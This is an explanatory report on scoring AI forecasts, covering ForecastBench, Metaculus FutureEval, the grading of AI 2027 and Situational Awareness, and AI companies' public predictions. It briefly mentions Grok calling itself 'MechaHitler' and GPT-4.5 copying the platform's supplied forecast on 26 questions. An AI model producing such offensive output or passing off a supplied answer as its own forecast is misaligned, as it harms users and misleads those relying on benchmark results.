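A price can also be wrong even when everyone knows it is wrong. If an event is priced at 5% and a trader is sure it won't happen by 2035, the trader can gain only about 5% by tying up money until then. Unless the platform pays interest, a savings account would probably earn more, so the price may stay too high. This matters most for questions about the distant future of AI.

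None of the three methods is always the most accurate. In the 2023 analysis, the weighted forecast did better than the median on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on questions about numbers and dates, where the gap was larger under the log score. Metaculus explained that the community had been overconfident on the number and date questions it forecast worst, and that extremising made the overconfidence worse.

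### Scoring only shared questions

Because of the base-rate problem, a platform can lower its average score by asking more questions whose answers are almost certain. ForecastBench's questions in September 2025 included one from Metaculus on whether the US would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu by the end of the year, and one from Manifold on whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. Average scores differ a lot even within Metaculus, whose community scored 0.092 at resolution on all topics and 0.198 on AI.

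The safest solution, as with hurricane models, is to compare forecasters only on questions that both answered. Metaculus does this in FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI systems and ten of its professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. For each question it calculates a head-to-head score. If the event happens, the score is

100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability).

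Suppose the AI team gives an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%. The AI team's result is its log score minus the professionals' log score, which is −22 if the event happens and +47 if it does not (based on the 40% and 25% chances they gave to it not happening). A hard question lowers both log scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out.

In the spring 2026 tournament, both sides were scored on the same 99 questions. Metaculus formed the AI team from the ten systems that did best on different questions. If it had chosen them by their scores on the 99 shared questions, some would have made the team by luck, and the comparison would have favored the AI side.

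Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on December 1 that the professionals beat the AI team by 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 70% and 69.8%. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two sides are equal. In the spring round, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.9 points in the professionals' favor to 2.4 in the AI team's.

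Forecasters can answer the same questions under different conditions. In the spring round, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts, while the AI systems answered in the last 90 minutes and could use slightly newer information. Metaculus' software also rejected numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so the AI systems weren't penalized for some of their worst answers.

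### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench can't rely on shared questions, because developers release new AI models all the time and superforecasters last answered its questions in July 2024. It therefore uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced for forecasters who have answered different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public code, sets out the calculation for questions taken from platforms:

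1. Take the platform's own forecast on the day the forecasts were due, and compute its Brier score. This is the question's difficulty.

2. Subtract the difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score on the same question.

3. Average the results over all the questions the forecaster answered. A negative average means the forecaster beat the platforms.

4. Add the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, which turns the result back into something like an ordinary Brier score.

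Here is an invented example in which Carla gets two easy questions and Dan gets two hard ones:

| Forecaster | Platform's forecast | Own forecast | Happened? | Difficulty | Brier score | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Carla | 10% | 20% | No | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Dan | 40% | 50% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| Dan | 50% | 40% | No | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

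Carla's average Brier score of 0.04 is much better than Dan's 0.205, but she did worse than the platform on both of her questions, while he did better on both of his. Their adjusted averages are +0.03 and −0.10. Adding 0.16, the average difficulty of the four questions, gives Carla 0.19 and Dan 0.06.

The formula from the first section explains why the subtraction helps. A forecast of f has an expected Brier score of (f − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the event's true probability. Subtracting the same expression for the platform's forecast, m, leaves

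(f − q)² − (m − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is, has disappeared. Forecasters can't change m, so they still do best by reporting the probability they believe.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from databases on subjects such as prices and conflicts, and have no platform forecast to subtract. ForecastBench scores these with a two-way fixed effects model, which assumes that each score is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some noise. Suppose Eve scores 0.10 on question A and 0.30 on question B, so B seems harder by 0.20. Finn answers only A and scores 0.08, 0.02 better than Eve. Gita answers only B and scores 0.25, 0.05 better than Eve. The model therefore rates Gita 0.03 better than Finn, though they answered no question in common and her raw score is much worse.

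### What the adjustment assumes

The calculation for platform questions is fair only if the platforms' errors, (m − q)², are about the same size on everyone's questions. If Dan's questions came from a market with three inattentive traders, beating it would be little evidence of his skill. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts and found that forecasters did better relative to the platform when its forecast was close to 50%. Their relative scores differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain questions, about twice the margin by which superforecasters beat the platforms (0.0173). But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions only raised their margin to 0.0179, so they hadn't gained from this effect.

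For database questions, the comparison depends on forecasters like Eve who connect one set of questions to another. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues compare them through a chain of other models. The comparison also requires Eve to be equally good on both questions. An AI model's knowledge gets out of date, which would make later questions look harder than they are. This is presumably why ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty a year after its training data ends.

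FRI tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. This is good evidence that the adjustment improves on raw scores, though a simulation can't include problems its designers didn't think of.

ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index, which FRI introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because people find Brier scores hard to understand. The index is

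(1 − √adjusted score) × 100,

where the adjusted score includes the average difficulty from step 4. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and an uninformed guess gets 50, as Epoch AI explains. But the average difficulty changes as new questions resolve. In April 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on platform questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6. Their forecasts were the same ones from 2024, and so was their margin over the platforms, but the average difficulty had risen by 37%. Index values from different months therefore can't be compared.

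A high index may also reflect copying. ForecastBench gives participants in its main ranking the platform's forecast from about ten days before their own is due. GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that number on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculates that a participant who always copied it would have had an index of 70.9 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models had a median index of 51.5 without the platform's forecast and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it every time.

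Dominus also finds that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the platforms, and that none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the entrants had seen, but the calculation uses the newer, more accurate price from the due date. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the older price. The superforecasters had also seen the older prices, and at least one wrote that a market's 36% looked about right.

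## How do research groups grade their own AI forecasts?

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities, so a formula can do most of the grading. Research groups more often publish a scenario or a list of predictions without probabilities, and then usually judge for themselves how closely events matched the text.

A prominent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to do all of its coding and then, during 2027, develop into superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at intellectual work. The scenario also gives numbers for things like benchmark scores and revenue. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, compares the numbers for 2025 with what happened.

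### Measuring a scenario's pace

The group expresses its results as a "pace of progress" multiplier. A pace of 1 means real progress matched the scenario's speed, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Suppose a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will double every six months, from $1 billion to $4 billion in a year, but actual revenue reaches only $2 billion by then. The scenario predicted $2 billion after six months, but it took twelve, so the pace is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5.

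Overall, the group found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure can also be used to estimate new dates for the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* predicts that the rise to superintelligence will start 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that takes 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, which means December 2027. The group gives a range of late 2027 to mid-2029 for the whole rise, then adjusts it to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

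The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

The overall figure also depends on how the group averages its results. It made 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. It sorted the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

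An invented example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power have a pace of 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, have a pace of 0.5. The mean of the 15 predictions is 0.73, but the mean of the five categories is 0.6. Stretching the scenario's calendar by each of the group's averages, with no allowance for a slowdown, gives these dates:

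| Average | Pace | Rise to superintelligence starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest figure | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Individual predictions, mean | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Individual predictions, median | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The AI Futures Project prefers the category averages because it considers computing power less central than the other areas. Most of its uncertainty is about what AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, and it can track their abilities directly. This is a good reason, especially since companies keep most details of their computing power secret. The choice also made the scenario look less accurate, so the group probably didn't make it to flatter itself. But it gave its reason alongside the results, and readers could trust the choice more if the group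 had named the average in April 2025.

### When the starting point moves

A pace can also change because forecasters revise their estimates of the past. *AI 2027* predicted how much AI tools would speed up AI software research (the group calls this uplift). METR later ran a controlled experiment in which software developers took longer with AI tools than without them. The group now thinks it overestimated uplift in early 2025, and its estimate for the end of 2025 is close to what it had assumed for the start of 2025.

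Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4, and the forecasters later decide that it rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Uplift grew by as much as they predicted, but its measured pace is zero because it ended at their original starting point of 1.2. This measure of pace therefore doesn't separate errors about the past from errors about growth.

The group reports that METR's time horizon at 80% success advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph the group had shared, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast trajectory from its April 2025 model. Because the graph contained an error, the corrected figure of 1.04 is more useful for judging the model, which the group has since replaced. But 0.66 is fairer for a track record because it is based on the curve that readers saw.

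A pace below 1 doesn't mean the forecasters' beliefs were wrong. The scenario's authors have said that the scenario ran faster than their median forecast. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's early review, point out that a story tends to be too fast if its writers pick the most likely next step every time, because a step can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking five. Picking the likelier duration every time gives a total of 20 months, but the average total is 32, and the chance that all ten steps take two months is 0.6%. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had worked partly in this way but also tried to keep the whole trajectory plausible. The group did not publish a probability range for the pace, so readers can't tell how surprising the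 group should have found a pace of 65%.

### The revised grade

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics and the averaging method, and used 75% to calculate new dates. Progress may have sped up relative to the scenario, but the group also changed its list of predictions. It removed its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power.

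Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but in a track record it removes misses as well as successes, and readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the new list. The US National Hurricane Center avoids this problem by comparing models on identical sets of forecasts. The AI Futures Project could similarly publish a second August figure covering only the predictions on both lists.

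The group's biggest error in August concerned how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey it had chosen as its measure shows no increase. The group thinks attention has grown a lot anyway, and wonders whether it should have picked another measure. It may be right, but forecasters have more reason to question a measure when the result contradicts their forecast.

### Verdicts on prose

Much of *AI 2027* is narrative, and in February the AI Futures Project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some of these verdicts are hard to check. One prediction was that AI assistants for everyday tasks would struggle to become widely used. The group marked it correct, but the prediction includes no number for "widely". Another was that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The group doubts that this was especially common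 but considers the spirit of the prediction correct because people let agents work more independently. It acknowledges that another passage, about how companies train their models, was already true when the scenario came out.

The group also recorded misses. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals were three to nine months behind, but the group estimates that the leading US company was at most two months ahead. In August the group added that a section called "China Wakes Up", in which the government merges the country's AI projects, did not seem to have come true by mid-2026.

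The scenario predicted no more incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, except those that users deliberately provoked. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed, and the group couldn't decide whether this counted against the prediction.

Other forecasters who grade their own predictions also appeal to the spirit of a prediction. One prediction in *Hurtling through 2026* was about whether AI could write a math paper good enough for a top journal. AI agents later settled more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write such a paper. The author called the prediction ambiguous but felt that AI had beaten it "in spirit". Readers interested in mathematical discovery may accept that grade, but it probably won't satisfy those who want to know whether AI can produce a finished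 paper.

### Counting hits and misses

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The following edition grades them as hits, partials or misses, with a one-line reason for each. The report has graded 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

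A partial grade usually means that a prediction was right about the general direction but wrong about a specific condition. The State of AI Report predicted a backlash against data centers in the United States, which did become a campaign issue, but it graded the prediction as partial because it had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results. Partial grades leave the most room for judgment. Counting all 13 as misses would make the overall hit rate 48%, and counting them all as hits would make it 67%. The latest batch had two hits, five partials and three misses, so its hit rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

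Even with perfect grading, a hit rate can't show skill, because it depends on how likely the events were. The accuracy Finley claimed for his tornado forecasts had the same problem. The authors argue that most of their predictions concerned unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so nobody should compare their record with a coin flip. This is plausible, but the record doesn't estimate how unlikely each event was.

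The list of 69 events is long enough to test the authors' skill, but it lacks a baseline, such as the average chance well-informed outsiders would have given the events. If that average was 30%, outsiders would have expected about 21 hits, and the authors' 33 would be strong evidence of skill, at least if the events were largely independent. If it was 50%, outsiders would have expected 34 or 35, and 33 would be ordinary.

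A hit rate also doesn't show how confident the forecasters were. Suppose one person gives each of the 69 predictions a 50% chance and another gives each a 90% chance. If partial hits count as misses, both have a hit rate of 48%, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.43.

The authors say their misses are more about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, although chips were at the center of US export controls by 2022. They rightly left the grade unchanged. If they had spread probabilities over several years, they would have earned some credit for being close under the continuous ranked probability score.

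They also conclude that they predict technology and its builders better than they predict dealmakers and governments. In their breakdown of 57 predictions by topic, they scored 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics, counting partly correct predictions as half. But only four predictions were about geopolitics, and they scored 67% on the six about policy. Policy and geopolitics together come to 55%, compared with 67% for research and industry. With ten predictions in the first group and 26 in the second, this difference could easily be chance.

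### Outsiders and Situational Awareness

An outside grader has no reputation at stake in the forecast but has to decide what the forecaster meant. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and an AI arms race between the United States and China. Graders have to pick out the essay's predictions themselves. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that collects public AI forecasts, tracks 22 predictions by Aschenbrenner, though some may not come from the essay.

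The two-year scorecard lists three of the eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source AI would fade, leaving the United States with a lasting advantage from secret methods. By mid-2026, the best open models were only about three to six months behind the leading closed ones.

A commenter objected that the most advanced models were still closed, which would make the prediction less clearly wrong. The scorecard's author replied that the essay's policy advice depended on the broader claim, but acknowledged that the verdict depends on how one reads the text. The author also said that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict. Stating this condition is a useful safeguard because it limits the author's freedom to change the verdict for other reasons.

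In *How did Leo do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Anthropic's model Claude compare the main claims of Aschenbrenner's essay with evidence up to March 2026. In the evaluation, AI revenue was rated his clearest miss, since he had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with months to go. Harris agreed that the rating seemed harsh and changed the wording.

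Another reader argued that the evaluation neglected the arms race, which was central to the essay, and saw no sign that one had begun. Harris added a section on China. A third reader thought that Chinese companies' progress counted somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favor, but saw little evidence that China was making an all-out push to build larger AI systems. An outside grade can therefore mislead by leaving out a prediction, even if all its verdicts are fair.

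### Three readings of one footnote

Graders disagree even about a prediction with a number in it. *AI 2027* predicted in a footnote that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Here is how three graders assessed it:

| Grader | Result used | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 74.5%, the best by mid-2025 | Surprisingly slow |
| *Checking in on AI-2027* | 82% on September 29, 2025 | About a month late |
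| A commenter on that review | The same 82%, as a gain of 12 points in six months | At least 33% slower than predicted |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% by trying each problem several times and having a scoring program choose among the answers. The reviewer counted this result because the benchmark is meant to measure ability, not cost. The commenter doubted that it should count, but calculated that even if it did, progress was two points a month instead of the predicted three. The footnote didn't specify the number of attempts, and "mid-2025" wasn't an exact deadline.

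The review also switched versions of the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 65% on the original version, but the review used scores of 62% and 70% from a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. The reviewer considers the two interchangeable because skilled people score about 70% on both. But OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31% between the versions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% to 36%. With differences that large, a three-point gap between a score and the prediction doesn't mean much.

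The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, follows 53 predictions from the *AI 2027* scenario. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Its author reports that 27 of the 53, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the emerging and untestable predictions raises this to 27 of 31, or 87%. The author also writes that most capability predictions are running behind, though only four predictions of any kind are listed as behind. Some late predictions may be listed as emerging instead, which would make the scenario's record look better than it is.

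The tracker's 51% is a share of predictions, while the AI Futures Project's 65% is a speed relative to the one predicted. Neither figure confirms the other, though the tracker's author calls them broadly in line. If every prediction in a scenario came true a month late, the share on time would be zero, but the pace could still be above 90%. The tracker also uses the AI Futures Project's grades as one of its reference points, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

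### How the records compare

Here is how the three kinds of grading do on the record criteria:

| Criterion | AI Futures Project | State of AI Report | Outside scorecards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, archived wording | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the original texts |
| Probabilities | No | No | No |
| Sources named in advance | For some numbers | Partly | Rarely |
| Every forecast included | Not after the August changes | Yes | The grader chooses |
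| Baseline | No | No | No |
| Outside grading | No, but the February data are public | No, but the data are public | Yes |

The State of AI Report has the most complete record. Of its 78 predictions, 69 have been graded and nine are still open. The AI Futures Project's grading gives more information about the size of each error. Neither can show that its forecasters did better than a simple alternative. *Checking in on AI-2027* suggests writing a slower scenario with dates for the same benchmarks. If that scenario had come out in April 2025, graders could now check whether it or AI 2027 was closer to what happened.

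Self-grading wasn't always more lenient than outside grading. The AI Futures Project graded its SWE-bench Verified forecast more harshly than the outside reviewer did, and it chose an average that made its scenario look worse. Outsiders may also have reasons to be generous or severe. The tracker's author admires *AI 2027* and hopes to make people take AI risks more seriously, while the two-year scorecard's author promotes their own website in the post.

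### RAND's case for independent validation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by the research organization RAND, recommends that outsiders regularly test influential AI forecasting models. It argues that these models deserve the same scrutiny as climate models or economic projections because they increasingly shape expectations and investment. Testers would challenge a model's main assumptions, check how much changing them alters its forecasts, and compare its predictions with outcomes as they arrive.

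RAND wants forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. It also wants universities, governments, civil society and international partnerships all to be able to test models. With several testers, the work could continue if one lost its funding or came under pressure. But independence alone won't produce reliable grades, since the graders of *AI 2027* disagreed about a single benchmark score. Testers would also need to agree beforehand on the deadline, the number of attempts and the method of averaging.

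RAND discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's text, with human researchers directing, checking and revising it. The researchers found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers. The drafts also sometimes overstated how confident a source was, a particularly serious error in a review of forecasts. RAND says its staff checked every reference and that any remaining errors don't materially affect the conclusions. It saw no systematic bias in the models' errors but acknowledges that different models may share blind spots.

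This shows how hard independence is to achieve, since the companies whose models drafted the review are among those whose future it discusses. Readers can still judge the review's argument for independent testing for themselves. *How did Leo do?* has the same problem, because Claude assessed predictions about an industry that includes its developer. In its acknowledgments, RAND also thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for his feedback.

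## Do AI companies keep records of their predictions?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish graded lists of their past predictions, though any of them may keep one privately. This is based on their best-known predictions and announcements, not a systematic search of their websites, so a published list may exist. Such a list would be useful because AI companies know things that outside forecasters can only guess, such as how much computing power they have ordered and how well their unreleased models perform.

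Anyone compiling a record from the companies' public statements has to separate forecasts from targets and casual remarks. A forecast is a considered claim about what will happen, while a target is something the company is trying to bring about. The company can assign more staff to a target, reinterpret it or drop it, so meeting one is better evidence of good planning than of foresight. An executive's remark may contain a forecast, but the wording is often loose and the company may not share the view. Other employees also make personal predictions. UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати* reports that Tao Lin, a safety specialist at Anthropic, thinks superhuman AI could appear within 15 months. Lin said this was his own forecast, not Anthropic's, so it doesn't belong in a record of the company's predictions.

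### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a question about jobs at a public event. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he thought that "in three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months.

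The first deadline passed in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. Only the first statement commits him to much, because the second says "may", which allows for any outcome. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure, so the survival of programming jobs doesn't count against his prediction.

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience, but he was discussing programming in general. He also didn't say whether he was counting all the code that AI drafts or only the code that engineers merge into the shared product. If AI drafts 900 lines and people write 100, AI's share of the drafts is 90%. If the engineers then discard half of the AI's lines and keep all of their own, AI's share of the merged code is 450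 out of 550 lines, or 82%.

Anthropic has since published a figure for merged code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors in April 2025 that well over 30% of the code engineers checked in involved AI suggestions they had accepted. The forecast comes out differently on each reading:

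| Reading of "the code" | Published figure | 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All production code | 27–41%, according to the AI Prophecy Index | No |
| Code merged at Google | Over 30% in April 2025 | Very unlikely |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Probably not |
| Code drafted at Anthropic | None, but Amodei claimed in October 2025 that the forecast had come true there | Possibly |

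The 27–41% comes from an undated assessment that AI helped to write, but even double the higher figure is below 90%. Google's share would have had to almost triple in five months to reach 90%. Anthropic's figure dates from eight months after the deadline, and its share was presumably lower at the deadline.

Amodei's statement was therefore wrong as a forecast about programming in general. If it is read as a forecast about Anthropic, it gave too early a date but was much closer to what happened than a forecast of no change would have been. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) makes a weaker claim, that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

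### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company thought it "plausible" that it would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. "Plausible" could mean 30% or 80%, so nobody can score this as a forecast. In *Research acceleration*, dated September 6, 2026, OpenAI called the intern a goal and announced that it had met that goal "according to our measurements".

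OpenAI used "research intern" to mean a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. An earlier summary of Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, based on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a more capable intern that could tackle such tasks "independently". That word may be the journalist's or the summarizer's, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. Readers could check whether it did if OpenAI had published a full definition in October 2025.

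Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in the research organization. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, and posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels.

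We would expect these figures if OpenAI had built a useful intern, but they don't show that it has. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew, which could explain some of the extra experiments.

The most relevant evidence is how often agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge this and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure leaves out failures, so the share of all such tasks that agents completed without help is even smaller. If agents succeeded at 60% of them, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without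 help. These tasks also take a person at most one working day, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days.

OpenAI's definition allows for "human direction", so human help doesn't contradict it. But the definition doesn't limit that direction or require a particular success rate. It could cover both a system that completes a three-day task after one instruction and one that researchers have to correct every hour. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

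OpenAI could still avoid this problem with its next goal, an AI researcher by 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI could publish a sample of tasks now, with the required success rate and the number of human interventions allowed, and ask outsiders to grade the results.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

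Anthropic has an index of how much of its research is automated, which it can recalculate as its models improve. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The index is a measurement, not a forecast, but forecasters can predict its future values. Anthropic could publish its own forecast for February 2027 and compare it with the result.

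Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If a newer model rates Claude's role more generously, the index will rise even if the work hasn't changed. Anthropic could test for this by having the new model rate the February work again, much as European weather forecasters rerun a frozen model to check whether the weather has become easier to predict.

Publishing such a number can also attract criticism. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the 26% appears on a list of Anthropic's actions that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, compiled.

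### When Anthropic expected powerful AI

On March 6, 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It defined "powerful AI" by four properties. Such a system would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person working at a computer, work on complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, and control equipment such as laboratory instruments through digital connections. Anthropic and Amodei have given several versions of when this would happen:

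| Source | Wording | When it would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The submission, Anthropic (2025) | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Practically never |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | If there is none by January 20, 2029 |
| Anthropic's web page about the submission | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | If there is none by about April 2027 |
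| Amodei at the March 2025 event | Two, three or "maybe four years", with "70 or 80 percent confidence" | If there is none by March 2029, the stated confidence counts against him |
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | "likely" if scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | If they hold and there is none by mid-2028, the word "likely" counts against him |

Anthropic could be graded right or wrong depending on whether someone quotes the submission or the web page. If powerful AI arrived in December 2027, it would be within the submission's range but too late for the web page. Amodei's statement at the March 2025 event is the closest to a proper forecast because it includes a probability. Scored at 75%, it would have a Brier score of 0.06 if such a system exists by March 2029 and 0.56 if not.

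By early December 2026, the period given on the web page had only just begun, so it is too early to call the forecast a miss. In late November, the page had no note about the outcome. Some of the properties will be hard to check even after the deadline passes. Anthropic named no test for matching Nobel Prize winners, and one demonstration with a laboratory robot might not show that a system can control equipment in general. The requirement to work alone for days or weeks is easier to test, though METR already struggles to measure the best models on much shorter tasks. "Emerge" could also refer to either a model inside a company or one available to the public.

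Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the first major stage of training, from November by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports the delay. Pretraining a leading model usually takes months, so this one is unlikely to be ready by early 2027. An existing model, or one from another company, would probably have to qualify for the forecast to come true on time.

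In the submission, Anthropic also projected that by 2027 training a single leading model would require networked computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. Because this forecast includes a number, it will be easier to grade, provided that companies disclose which data centers they used for the same training run. The submission's call for 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 is a recommendation to the government, so it doesn't belong in Anthropic's forecasting record.

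### Altman's agents and Musk's deadline

In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this "Missed". OpenAI's own figures partly support that grade. Its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, so large effects at ordinary companies by then seem unlikely. But the prediction is too hedged to grade confidently, because Altman wrote "may" and "first", and on a literal reading a few companies with productive agents would have been enough.

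Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was less cautious. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the following year. The Ledger also marks this "Missed". Musk didn't define "smarter", and AI systems already beat everyone at some tasks, such as chess, but the forecast was wrong on any broad definition of intelligence. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the cutoff for a gold medal, so every human gold medalist did at least as well, even in a subject that suits AI. "Probably" implies more than 50%, so the forecast's Brier score would be above 0.25.

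### A forecast registered before the result

AI companies can make precise forecasts when they choose to. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions OpenAI made about the model before it finished training it.

The first prediction was about the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss is essentially the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. OpenAI trained much smaller models, measured their losses on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data, and fitted the curve

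L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the final loss, and a, b and c are numbers estimated from the small models. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards c as computing power grows. Each small model used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results from it, and reported that the prediction closely matched the final loss.

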